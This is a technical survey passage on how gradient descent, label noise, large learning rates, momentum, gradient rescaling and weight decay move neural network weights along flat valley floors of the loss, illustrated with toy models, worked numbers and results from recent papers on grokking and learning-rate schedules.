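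The power law fitted the measurements closely, with an r² of at least 0.98, but this does not confirm the porous mechanism, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated the spectral dimension from the slope of the same distance curve. The spectral dimension therefore takes whatever value reproduces that slope. The limit of 1 on the exponent is a more independent test, and the exponents of all six networks were within it. When Adam replaced SGD, the exponent of the smallest language model exceeded the limit, at about 1.14, but the theory does not fully cover Adam.

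Another experiment trained 50 identical networks on MNIST from different random starts. Their local learning coefficients were all between 18 and 24, but their spectral dimensions ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. The negative values come from unreliable estimates early in training. The spread among the other values suggests that local geometry alone is a poor predictor of how fast the weights will travel in a particular run.

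The theory also assumes that the weights approach a steady distribution. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that label noise could keep them flowing instead. In runs set up to produce grokking, they saw sudden large jumps in the weights when the batch size was small, which their equation does not describe.

### Hopping between valleys, then freezing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked when a training run settles into one valley. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, saved the weights at many points, and continued from each with gradient descent on the full training set. Without gradient noise, each continuation descended into the nearest valley, which showed where SGD had been when the weights were saved.

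Continuations from later points ended in flatter valleys with a lower test loss than continuations from early points. Yang and colleagues compared the test images that each endpoint misclassified to decide whether two endpoints were in the same valley. The freezing time was the point after which all endpoints made similar mistakes.

The experiment was repeated with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting. More noise, from a larger learning rate or a smaller batch, delayed freezing when time was measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. It also led to flatter solutions that were more scattered across runs. The effect on test accuracy was small.

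In most settings, the network had settled into a valley by the time it reached perfect training accuracy, so this kind of hopping between valleys is unlikely to explain movement long after the fit.

Their two-valley model explains why more noise favours flatter valleys. Training progresses along direction y, and a single valley splits into two along direction x. The two valleys are equally deep, but one is wider. As y increases, the barrier between them rises and both become flatter. The noise is proportional to the curvature, so it is weaker in the wider valley, and the weights rarely escape that valley.

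Suppose the wider valley has half the curvature of the sharper one. If the noise were the same in both, the weights would spend about 67% of their time in the wider valley. If the noise is instead proportional to curvature, and the barrier is twice as high as the effective temperature (a measure of noise strength) in the sharper valley, the formula gives 91%. Doubling the noise lowers this to 82%, so more noise seems to weaken the bias toward the wider valley.

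But more noise also lets the weights keep hopping between valleys for longer. By the time they freeze, the barrier is higher even relative to the stronger noise, and the ratio of barrier height to noise determines how much more likely they are to end up in the wider valley. In the simulations, more noise therefore made the weights more likely to settle there.

Yang and colleagues cite loss barriers on the paths between endpoints as evidence of separate valleys. This evidence is weak, because Garipov and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. The measurement of freezing is more robust because it depends on the networks' mistakes, not on a map of the loss landscape.

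### Distance without a change in function

The distance the weights travel need not match how much the function changes. In the model uv, moving along the valley floor from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of about 9 without changing the function. In the model px + qy, the move from (3, −1) to (1, 1) covers only about 2.8 but corrects the test prediction.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found a similar separation in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. He followed the model through two trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. For 16 elements of Python whose grammar largely determines the next token, the loss at those positions settled within the first 4% of training, but the group of neurons that responded most to each element kept changing until the end. By then, only 14% of the neurons in the group at the 4% mark were still in it, and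 removing that earlier group did not clearly do more harm than removing random neurons.

Wilam also measured the weights of one layer. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 0.65 times as far as a free random walk early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training. He concluded that the walk was confined to a shrinking region. Removing the current neurons did more damage as training went on, so something useful was still changing while the loss was stable.

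### Telling drift from diffusion

The squared distance can grow with an exponent of 1 even if the weights are not on a random walk. If a weight moves in one direction without any randomness, but its speed falls as 1/√t, its distance is proportional to √t and its squared distance to t, as in ordinary diffusion.

The opposite mistake is also easy to make in a large network. Suppose a million weights each take random steps of size 0.001, and one more weight drifts by 0.001 per step. After 10,000 steps, the drifting weight has moved by 10, while each of the others has typically moved by 0.1. The drift makes up only about 1% of the total squared distance, and the measured exponent is 1.01. If the test loss depends mainly on that one weight, the exponent barely reflects the movement that matters.

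Repeating a run from the same weights with different random batches would help to separate drift from diffusion, because drift carries all the copies the same way and diffusion scatters them. Another approach is to measure whether the direction of movement persists. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) did this in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Stronger weight decay made the direction more persistent, while more momentum made it less persistent at the same training loss, even though momentum smooths the gradient.

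## What large steps, momentum and rescaled gradients do in a ravine

The learning rate, momentum and gradient rescaling change how fast the weights move along the valley floor, and sometimes in which direction. Large steps can move the weights along the floor even without gradient noise, because they make the weights bounce between the valley walls.

### Bouncing towards a flatter floor

Suppose the model with weights u and v starts at u = 4 and v = 0.2525, just off the floor, with η = 0.126. The curvature h across the floor there is about 16.06, so the stability limit 2/h is about 0.1245, slightly below the learning rate. Each step flips the sign of the error uv − 1 and increases its size by about 2.4%. After about 140 steps, the size of the error has grown from 0.01 to about 0.13, and the loss has risen from 0.00005 to about 0.009.

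The weights do not diverge, because every step also multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². This factor is very close to 1 while the error is small, but its effect matters once the error is large. The weights move along the floor until the curvature is below 2/0.126, or about 15.87. Each bounce is then smaller than the last, and the weights settle near u = 3.95 and v = 0.25, where the curvature is about 15.7.

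The general reason is the one behind noise-induced drift. Suppose the weights are a distance x from a point on the floor, along the steepest direction e. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSe + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness, and ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at the point on the floor. As before, the middle term averages out and the last one does not. Each gradient step therefore includes a small step down the slope of the sharpness, of size ½ηx² times that slope. Gradient noise keeps x away from zero by chance, whereas too large a learning rate does it without any randomness.

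### Sharpness held at the limit

On the floor uv = 1 this happens once, because the floor is level and nothing pushes the weights back to its sharper parts. In neural networks it recurs. In 2021 Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reported that training with exact gradients typically settles into a regime where the sharpness hovers around 2/η, which they called the edge of stability.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, illustrate it with a vision transformer that they trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose as training went on, a common tendency known as progressive sharpening, and reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. A cycle then began:

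1. The sharpness passes 2/η, and the weights start to bounce along the steepest direction.
2. The bounces grow until the training loss goes up.
3. The push towards lower sharpness grows with the square of the bounces, so the sharpness suddenly drops.
4. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the bounces die down, and progressive sharpening takes over again.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked out this feedback for a single unstable direction. They also proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent follows the path it would take if it were confined to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Usually several directions reach the limit together, and their bounces interact in complicated, often chaotic ways. In the vision transformer, a second direction reached the limit at around step 3,600.

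Cohen and colleagues avoid following each bounce by averaging over them. The averaged path obeys a smooth equation that they call a central flow. With one unstable direction, it is gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness, and the strength of the penalty depends on the average of x². Only one value of that average keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

average of x² = 2 (−∇L · ∇S) / ‖∇S‖².

At this value, the push from the bounces cancels the part of the downhill movement that would increase the sharpness, while the rest of the movement continues.

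Suppose the floor of a ravine has two directions, y and z, and the loss is ½(10 + 10y)x² − 0.01y − 0.01z. The floor slopes equally along y and z, but the ravine narrows as y grows. With η = 0.1, each step adds 0.001 to both y and z. After 1,000 steps from y = 0, y reaches 1 and the curvature across the ravine reaches 20, the limit for stable steps. Any small displacement in x then grows into bounces whose average x² is 0.002, just enough to hold y at about 1. Movement along z continues at the same speed, so the underlying loss falls half as fast as before. Cutting the learning rate to 0.05 would let y grow again for a while, but it would halve the speed in both directions, so the loss would fall no faster than it does with y held at 1.

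Large steps can therefore speed up or slow down progress along the floor, depending on how much of the downhill direction leads into narrower parts of the ravine. This is hard to see in the loss curve, because the measured loss is the loss along the central flow plus the extra loss from the bounces. In theory, the loss along the central flow falls steadily even when the measured loss goes up and down.

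The derivation is informal, but the measurements support it. In the vision transformer, the weights stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from ordinary gradient flow after the sharpness reached the limit. The formula for x² also matched the measured size of the bounces. Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect in RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Its bouncing moves the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where the optimiser can take larger steps. The theory covers only exact gradients and assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

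### Large steps on a level floor

MacDonald and Vidal studied large steps near an exactly level floor, the zero-loss set of a model trained with squared error on any number of examples. They proved that, close to the flattest part of the floor, gradient descent splits into two linked motions. The weights bounce along the steepest direction while gradient descent on the sharpness moves them along the floor, with a step size proportional to the square of the bounce's size.

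What happens next depends on the sharpness at the flattest part, which sets a critical learning rate of 2 divided by that sharpness:

- Below the critical rate, the weights may at first move away from the floor. The bounces then die out exponentially, and so does the movement along the floor. The weights normally stop before they reach the flattest part.
- At the critical rate, the bounces shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t after t steps, and the weights do reach the flattest part.
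- Slightly above it, the weights end up jumping for ever between two points on opposite walls, centred on the flattest part. The distance between the points grows as the square root of the excess.

In the model uv, the flattest minimum is u = v = 1 and the critical rate is 1. With η = 1.02, two equal weights end up alternating between about 1.063 and 0.923, so the output alternates between 1.13 and 0.85. The earlier example used η = 0.126, far below the critical rate, and the weights moved only from 4 to 3.95 before they stopped.

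MacDonald and Vidal confirmed the three kinds of behaviour by factorising small matrices into three layers, with five runs of each kind. Their theorems apply only near the flattest part of the floor, and they expect the theorems to cover progressive sharpening or the edge of stability only at the very end of training. Below the critical learning rate, the bouncing soon stops and the weights stop moving along the level floor, whereas label noise keeps them moving for as long as training lasts.

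### A river at the bottom of the valley

If the floor slopes, the weights keep moving, and a larger learning rate moves them faster. A popular account of how language models train is based on this idea. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve over a number of steps fixed in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate briefly, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it rapidly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss is higher than under the cosine schedule, but when the rate drops, the loss falls sharply, often to a lower final value.

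Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a loss shaped like a valley with a river at the bottom. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient always points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. Their other main assumptions are that every other direction is much steeper, that the river turns slowly and that its slope is never zero.

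Under these assumptions, gradient descent that starts on the river stays close to it, and after k steps it has travelled about as far as a gradient flow confined to the river would in time ηk. With gradient noise, the weights bounce around on the hillsides instead of settling on the river. The expected loss is then the sum of a river part, which depends on how far downstream the weights are, and a hill part, which is proportional to the learning rate and to the total variance of the noise. Wen and colleagues proved the noisy case only for a straight river with noise that acts purely across it.

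Suppose the river starts at a loss of 2 and drops by 0.1 per unit of distance, the hillsides have a curvature of 10, and the total noise variance is 400. The variance formula for a quadratic wall puts the hill part at a quarter of the learning rate times the noise variance. (The theorem of Wen and colleagues has a half in place of the quarter, but the argument needs only the proportionality.) After 5,000 steps, the approximate losses are:

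| Learning rate | River part | Hill part | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | 1.95 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
| 0.01 throughout | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.01, then cut to 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The run with the higher rate has a higher measured loss, although it has moved ten times as far along the valley floor. The loss reflects this progress only after a few hundred steps at the lower rate bring the weights down from the valley walls. Using the lower rate from the start would have made the loss curve look better but produced a worse final model.

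Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 20 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then continued for 5 billion more, once at the same rate and once with a decaying rate. They measured the loss along the straight line between the starting and final weights of each continuation. With the constant rate, the loss was lower in the middle of the line than at either end, as if the two sets of weights lay on opposite sides of a valley. With the decaying rate, the loss fell smoothly from the starting weights to the final ones.

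These results are good evidence for the hill part but weaker evidence for a river, because random displacements in any bowl-shaped loss also partly cancel halfway between two points. A somewhat stronger test is to resume training from the decayed weights at the old high rate, without going back to the weights from before the decay. This should work if the decay phase also makes real progress downstream. Wen and colleagues tried it on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, saving a finished model at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The single run reached a lower validation loss than the version that went back each time, and it did about as well as separate runs with a cosine schedule tuned for each budget.

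They also suggest that flat directions come from near-certain facts and steep ones from ambiguous continuations. In their artificial language, each sentence names a city and then one of its inhabitants, and the model learns the distribution of names in each city. At the minimum, the sum of a city's curvatures equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. The curvatures sum to about 0.02 if 99% of the people in a city are called Ken and the rest share another name, and to 0.5 if two names are equally common. A high learning rate therefore makes progress on the facts while the predictions for ambiguous words keep fluctuating, and those predictions become calibrated as the rate decays.

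The main weakness is assuming a single flat direction, clearly separated from the others. Meterez and colleagues found a gradual spread of curvatures in a language model, with no clear gap. Wen and colleagues define a river with more than one dimension but leave the proofs to later work.

### The ravine method

Gel'fand and Tsetlin's ravine method of 1961 was an early attempt to move faster along a floor without making the steps across it unstable. Attouch and Fadili, in *From the Ravine Method to the Nesterov Method and Vice Versa*, write it as two operations that alternate:

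w = y − η∇L(y)

next y = w + β(w − previous w).

The first is an ordinary gradient step from the current point y, which brings the weights down towards the floor. The second continues past the landing point w, along the line from the previous landing point to w, by a fraction β of the distance between them. Because both landing points are near the floor, this line runs roughly along it.

On the loss 5a² + 0.005b², with η = 0.05, plain gradient descent needs about 9,200 steps to reduce b to a hundredth of its starting value, while the ravine method with β = 0.9 needs about 890. The ravine method still shrinks a, the steep direction, by about a third per step on average.

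Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, from 1983, performs the same two operations in the opposite order, first extrapolating and then taking the gradient step. Attouch and Fadili prove that the points at which Nesterov's method evaluates the gradient are exactly the points y of the ravine method, so the guarantees for one method also apply to the other. For smooth convex losses, the gap to the minimum shrinks as 1/k² after k steps if the coefficient β rises towards 1 as 1 − α/k, with α at least 3. Momentum with a fixed coefficient gives a rate of 1/k. Gel'fand and Tsetlin used a fixed coefficient and did not prove convergence.

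### Momentum and the largest usable learning rate

Modern optimisers mostly use Polyak's heavy-ball momentum, which follows a running average m of the gradients:

new m = βm + (1 − β) × gradient, and new w = w − η × new m.

A gradient that always points the same way keeps its full size in this average. When the weights bounce from wall to wall by the same amount at every step, the gradient has a constant size g but changes sign each time. The average then also alternates in sign, with size g(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is g/19 for β = 0.9. Momentum therefore leaves movement along the floor almost unchanged and cuts the steps across it to a nineteenth, so the learning rate can be 19 times as large before the bounces begin to grow.

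This factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β) is a classical result for quadratic losses. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proves that it still holds, to leading order, in the valley described by Wen and colleagues, where the floor bends and the steep directions rotate. The weights stay close to the floor, and their speed along it is proportional to η and hardly depends on β. According to Lu and colleagues, momentum speeds up training mainly because it permits a larger learning rate.

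That conclusion depends partly on how the update is written. Many programs omit the factor 1 − β, so a steady gradient builds up to 1/(1 − β) times its size. With β = 0.9, momentum then moves the weights ten times as fast along the floor at the same learning rate, but raises the largest usable rate by a factor of only 1.9. The product of the speed factor and the rate factor is 19 in both versions.

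Lu and colleagues also improved the result for plain gradient descent. Wen and colleagues had proved that it tracks the river, but only for learning rates below γ/(2γ_max²), where γ_max bounds the largest curvature and γ is roughly the smallest curvature among the steep directions. With γ_max = 100 and γ = 1, the old bound is 0.00005, while the new one is close to the stability limit of 0.02.

They checked the theory on the loss 2(x₂ − sin x₁)² − 0.1x₁, whose floor follows a sine curve and slopes gently downwards. At η = 0.4, plain gradient descent bounced across the ravine and made no lasting progress, while momentum with β = 0.9 followed the bends. After 1,000 steps, stable runs with the same learning rate had nearly the same loss, regardless of β. The largest stable learning rate grew roughly as (1 + β)/(1 − β + 0.05), where the 0.05 reflects the curvature and turning of the floor. At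 β = 0.9, this gives about 13 times the limit for plain gradient descent. With β = 0.999, no learning rate worked.

In the language-model experiments, the gain was smaller again. Lu and colleagues trained a GPT-Neo model with about 20 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and lowered the learning rate sharply over the last 15% of the steps. With stochastic gradients and heavy-ball momentum, the final losses were:

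| β | Training loss, η = 0.1 | Training loss, η = 1 | Validation loss, η = 0.1 | Validation loss, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.867 | diverged | 2.066 | diverged |
| 0.9 | 1.843 | 1.594 | 2.065 | 1.781 |
| 0.95 | 1.840 | 1.602 | 2.073 | 1.783 |

At the lower rate, momentum made almost no difference. At the higher rate, training worked only with momentum and reached clearly better losses, as the theory predicts. However, the curve that Lu and colleagues fitted to the largest usable rates rises by a factor of only about 4.6 between β = 0 and β = 0.9. For Adam, the fitted curve rises by only about a third over the same range, and the largest usable rate fell again as the momentum parameter approached 1. The experiments support the direction of the effect but not the factor of 19, which applies to a ravine with a very flat and nearly straight floor.

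### Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

In a network that groks, the fast and slow movements might correspond to fitting and generalising. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, started from this conjecture. They treated the gradient of each weight as a signal that varies over training steps, and assumed that its slowly varying part drives the late generalisation. Their method strengthens that part by adding a multiple of the average of recent gradients to the current one:

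modified gradient = g + λ × (average of the last 100 gradients).

Here λ is the strength of the amplification, not the weight decay. With λ = 5, a gradient that never changes becomes six times as large, while one that flips sign at every step stays nearly the same. The optimiser then uses the modified gradient as usual. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so making every gradient six times as large would have almost no effect. The amplification instead makes steady gradients larger relative to fluctuating ones.

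Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer with about 423,000 weights that learned multiplication modulo 97. It fitted the training data after about 500 steps. The number of steps needed to reach 95% validation accuracy varied greatly:

| Gradient after fitting | Steps to 95% | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39,890 | 1 |
| Ordinary plus amplified average, from the first step | 2,940 | 13.6 |
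| Ordinary plus amplified average, only after step 500 | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Amplified average alone | not reached | none |

The third row matters most for a theory of slow movement, because the change came entirely after the network had fitted the data. The last row shows that the slow part alone is not enough. Adding weight decay of 0.01 to the amplified version brought the speed-up to about 50 times, although the same weight decay without amplification made training unstable.

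Storing 100 past gradients takes a lot of memory and made each step take 2.4 times as long in one test. Lee and colleagues therefore also used a running average, which needs only as much extra memory as one copy of the weights. This version cut the delay 22-fold in a three-layer network that they had set up to grok on handwritten digits, and raised its final accuracy from 89.8% to 91.2%.

They also measured how far the weights moved. In ordinary training, the distance between the weights at step 500 and at step 300,000 was nearly 600 times the distance between the initial weights and those at step 500. With amplification, the later distance was only about twice the earlier one, and the final weights were 16 times closer to the start than in ordinary training. The comparison overstates how far the weights had to move to generalise, since the ordinary network had already generalised by step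 40,000 and kept moving. Even so, the network can reach a generalising solution much closer to its starting point, so the long distance results from the optimiser's route rather than the task's requirements.

### Equal speed in every direction

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) equalises the speeds in different directions within a single step, instead of averaging over many. The gradient for one layer of a network is a matrix G. Singular value decomposition writes G as USVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and S holds the strength of the gradient in each. The method sets all the non-zero strengths to 1 and updates the layer with UVᵀ. If G has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an ordinary step is a thousand times longer in the first, while the modified step is equally long in both.

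Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob analysed delayed generalisation in a linear classifier with two input features. The first feature determines the correct label, and the second is irrelevant and has a small variance ε. The training points all lie well away from the true boundary, and the test points all lie in the narrow wedge where a tilted boundary gives the wrong answer. The curvature of the squared-error loss is of order 1 for the first weight and ε for the second, so the loss surface is a ravine with a very gently sloping floor.

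Gradient descent quickly learns the first weight, which is enough to classify all the training points correctly. The second weight starts at an arbitrary value and shrinks by a factor of only 1 − ηε per step. Until it is small, the boundary stays tilted and the test error stays on a high plateau. If the second weight starts τ times too large, with τ well above 1, the plateau lasts about ln τ/(ηε) steps. For ε = 0.001, η = 0.1 and τ = 10, that is about 23,000 steps. If the update is first multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, the error in every weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per step, and the same reduction takes about 22 steps. With a small enough initialisation, plain gradient descent also has only a short plateau, whose length grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

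The theorem concerns plain gradient descent in this linear model. The covariance correction motivates the egalitarian rule, but it is a different rule, and the evidence for networks comes from experiments. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob trained two-layer ReLU networks on modular arithmetic and on sparse parity. The table gives the number of passes through the training data, and the time, needed to reach 95% accuracy:

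| Task | Passes, SGD | Passes, egalitarian | Seconds, SGD | Seconds, egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 79 | 10,099 | 222 | 133 | 12.5 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 5,392 | 116 | 157 | 10.9 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 5,715 | 107 | 115 | 10.4 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 400 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28.3 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36.3 |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 50 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 50.5 |

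In these tests, the method needed 15 to 72 times fewer passes but was only 2.5 to 14.5 times faster, because the decomposition slows each pass. A simpler variant that only divides each column of G by its length often took less time on the arithmetic tasks, but it never reached 95% on the hardest parity task. Approximate decompositions were sometimes faster than exact ones, but they sometimes failed.

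Setting every strength to 1 causes problems near a minimum. An ordinary step shortens as the gradient shrinks, but the egalitarian step keeps its length. It also magnifies weak directions, even if they contain mostly noise. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switch back to ordinary SGD once the validation loss shows that the network has generalised. The Muon optimiser, which other researchers have used to train large language models, applies a similar equalisation to the running average of the gradients.

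The singular directions of a layer's gradient are not the directions of high and low curvature, so the speed-up alone does not show that the network was crossing a flat valley floor. Every network in the table also had weight decay, between 0.0001 and 0.01, which pulls the weights toward zero throughout the slow stage that the method shortens.

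## How weight decay pulls the weights along the floor

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, in addition to the gradient step. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, it removes a hundred-thousandth of each weight per step. This makes almost no difference on the walls of a ravine, but on a level floor it can be the only steady force on the weights, and over enough steps it can move them a long way.

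### A weak pull that nothing opposes

Suppose the model uv starts at u = 4 and v = 0.35, a short way up the wall. The slopes of the loss are 0.14 for u and 1.6 for v. Weight decay adds λu = 0.004 and λv = 0.00035, so the loss pulls about 400 times as hard as weight decay. About 30 steps later the weights are at the floor, near u = 4 and v = ¼, where the slope of the loss is almost zero but the pull of weight decay is still about 0.004.

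Most of the pull from weight decay points along the valley floor. A small part, about 0.0005, points across the floor and pushes the weights up the wall until the slope of the loss cancels it, when uv is about 0.0001 below 1. Nothing cancels the part along the floor, so the weights move along it.

Their speed follows from the rule for u² − v². With weight decay, each step changes it exactly as follows, where r is the error uv − 1:

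new (u² − v²) = ((1 − ηλ)² − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

On the floor r is tiny, and the factor is almost exactly 1 − 2ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, u² − v² therefore falls by a factor of e about every 50,000 steps. Starting from u = 4, the weights reach u = 2.46 after 50,000 steps, 1.60 after 100,000 and 1.03 after 250,000. They follow the same path as under label noise with σ = 0.1, but 20 times faster. They settle just short of u = v = 1, where uv = 0.999 and the training loss is 0.0000005.

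The weights take on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to reach the valley floor, where h is the curvature across the ravine, and on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to move along it. Moving along the floor therefore takes roughly h/λ times as many steps as reaching it, whatever the learning rate. With label noise, however, a smaller learning rate slows the movement along the floor more than the descent to it.

In the model uv, label noise and weight decay lead to the same place because the squared norm, u² + v², is also the curvature across the floor. In the model px + qy, label noise cannot move the weights along the floor p + q = 2, but weight decay can, because the norm varies along the floor while the curvature does not. Weight decay multiplies p − q by 1 − ηλ at each step, moving the weights from p = 3, q = −1 towards p = q = 1. With the same η and λ, the loss on the test example x = 1, y = 0 falls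 from 2 to 0.02 in about 230,000 steps. From a point off the floor, the training loss falls to a hundredth of its initial value in only about 115 steps.

### Two phases at two speeds

Boursier and colleagues proved that training splits into these two phases for a wide class of losses. They add ½λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, and study gradient flow on the sum. A time t in their theorem corresponds to t/η steps of gradient descent. They make three assumptions:

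- The loss is smooth and built from ordinary functions such as polynomials, exponentials and logarithms, which rules out losses that wiggle infinitely often.
- Without weight decay, the weights stay within a bounded region. Together with the first assumption, this guarantees that they converge to a point. It excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because their weights grow without limit.
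- The points with zero gradient around that landing point form a smooth surface of local minima, and every non-zero curvature on it stays above some positive constant.

Weight decay hardly matters in the first phase. At time t, the paths with and without weight decay differ by at most λte^(ct) times the largest norm in the region, where c bounds the curvature there. If λ is small enough, this gap stays small up to a time of order ln(1/λ), which grows without limit as λ shrinks. The weights have therefore nearly reached the floor before weight decay has any visible effect.

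The second phase becomes visible at times of order 1/λ, or after about 1/(ηλ) steps. Boursier and colleagues speed up time by a factor of 1/λ, which shrinks the whole first phase to an instant. The weights then start from the landing point and move with velocity equal to minus the part of w that points along the floor. This is gradient flow on the squared norm, restricted to the floor. In the model uv, it makes u² − v² shrink at a rate of 2 per unit of rescaled time, which matches the factor 1 − 2ηλ per step.

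The theorem also shows that, for small λ, the final weights are close to a point where the norm has no slope along the floor. This point may not have the smallest norm on the whole floor. If the slow path approaches a strict local minimum of the norm, training ends near that minimum.

The earlier *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that, with large initial weights and small weight decay, the sudden change in test accuracy comes from an early tendency towards overfitting solutions and a later one that corrects it. Boursier and colleagues do not assume large initial weights or a particular type of network, and they describe the path between the two solutions as well as its end.

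### Following the landing point

The second phase is hard to analyse directly. On the faster clock, the gradient of the loss is multiplied by 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. Boursier and colleagues get round this by tracking a different point. For any weights w, let Φ(w) be the place where plain gradient flow, without weight decay, would eventually take them. The proof then has four steps:

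1. Every point on a path of plain gradient flow leads to the same landing point, so movement caused by the loss never changes Φ(w), however strong the gradient is.
2. Only weight decay can change Φ(w). Near the floor, a push across the ravine has no effect on the landing point, since gradient flow undoes it. A push along the floor moves the landing point by the same amount.
3. The landing point therefore drifts along the floor at a moderate speed that does not depend on how steep the walls are.
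4. The walls keep the actual weights close to their landing point, and the distance between the two tends to zero as λ does.

In the model uv, the value of u² − v² determines the landing point on each branch, and only weight decay changes it.

Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, gives a shorter argument for why the weights stay near the floor. He assumes squared error and adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, without the factor ½, so his λ has twice the effect. Gradient flow never increases the sum of the loss and the penalty, so if the weights start on the floor, the loss never exceeds λ times their initial squared norm. A small enough λ therefore keeps them as close to the floor as one likes throughout training.

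Muşat also proves that close to the floor the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the floor is at most a constant times the distance from the floor. Under weight decay, that distance and the gradient are both of order λ, so the part of the gradient along the floor is only of order λ². Weight decay's pull is of order λ, so it dominates. With gradient noise, the weights stay further from the floor, and the small part of the gradient along the floor produces the noise-driven drift.

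### The quickest way to a smaller norm

Any pull towards zero tends to reduce the norm of the weights. Muşat makes the stronger claim that the norm falls as fast as it can while the weights stay on the floor. He illustrates this by training the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ to add three numbers, using one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The floor is the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3, and its point of smallest norm is (1, 1, 1), where the model adds any three numbers correctly. In four runs from different starting points, the weights first dropped to the plane and then moved straight to (1, 1, 1).

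The second part of the path is straight because the floor is flat. The part of the weights along the plane is their difference from (1, 1, 1), and weight decay shrinks every coordinate of that difference by the same factor. From (3, 1, −1), for example, the weights pass through about (1.74, 1, 0.26) once the difference has shrunk by a factor of e. On a curved floor, the weights have to change direction as they move.

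His two-weight version is the model px + qy. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights (p, q) first move to about (0, 2) and then to about (1, 1). The training loss is very low after about 10 steps, and the test loss after a few hundred. In the runs with λ between 0.01 and 0.2, a smaller λ takes longer but ends closer to the right answer. Both weights end at about 0.91 with λ = 0.2 and at about 0.995 with λ = 0.01.

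Muşat then removed the first phase. He took a two-layer network for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden ReLU units, and simulated only the first layer. At every step he set the second layer to the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, so the training loss was always zero. The first layer moved to reduce the total squared norm of both layers. In five runs on 70% of the addition table, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps, began to rise at about 1,000 and was perfect after about 2,000. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the first layer by a factor of e in 1,000 steps, so generalisation took about twice that time.

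The first layer also developed the circular arrangement of numbers that researchers have found in ordinary networks trained on this task. The simulation is good evidence that movement along a level floor can produce delayed generalisation, because no other kind of movement was possible. It does not show that ordinary training follows the same path, since a real second layer does not adjust perfectly at every step.

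### Matrices, curves and hidden simplicity

Boursier and colleagues tested their theorem on matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. They generated a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and gave the model half of the entries. The model was UVᵀ, where U and V were both 20 × 10, so it had 400 weights to fit about 200 entries. They used η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 and started from random weights of typical size 1.

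The training loss fell quickly to zero, but the test loss stayed high. By about time 1 (100 steps), the singular values of UVᵀ, which measure its strength in different directions, had settled at large positive values. Much later, all but three of them began to shrink towards zero, and by about time 10,000 (a million steps), the model had recovered the original matrix.

To produce a singular value s, the two factors need a combined squared norm of at least 2s, just as u² + v² is at least 2 on the floor uv = 1. Minimising the norm therefore minimises the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank.

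In a second experiment, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units learned a curve from 10 points. The true curve was the sum of three ReLU functions. The network soon fitted the points with an irregular curve and much later moved to a simpler one with fewer kinks. In a third, the model was a sum of 61 waves, with each coefficient written as a product uv. This is the running example repeated once per wave, with 12 training points connecting the copies. Three of the 61 coefficients were non-zero in the true function, and weight decay eventually found them. The approximate times, measured as steps multiplied by the learning rate, were:

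| Experiment | λ | Weights on the floor | Norm begins to fall | Good solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion | 0.001 | 1 | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ReLU network | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sum of waves | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The norm begins to fall at a time of about 1/λ in the last two cases, as predicted, and somewhere near it in the first. Training takes 10 to 100 times as long to reach the good solution.

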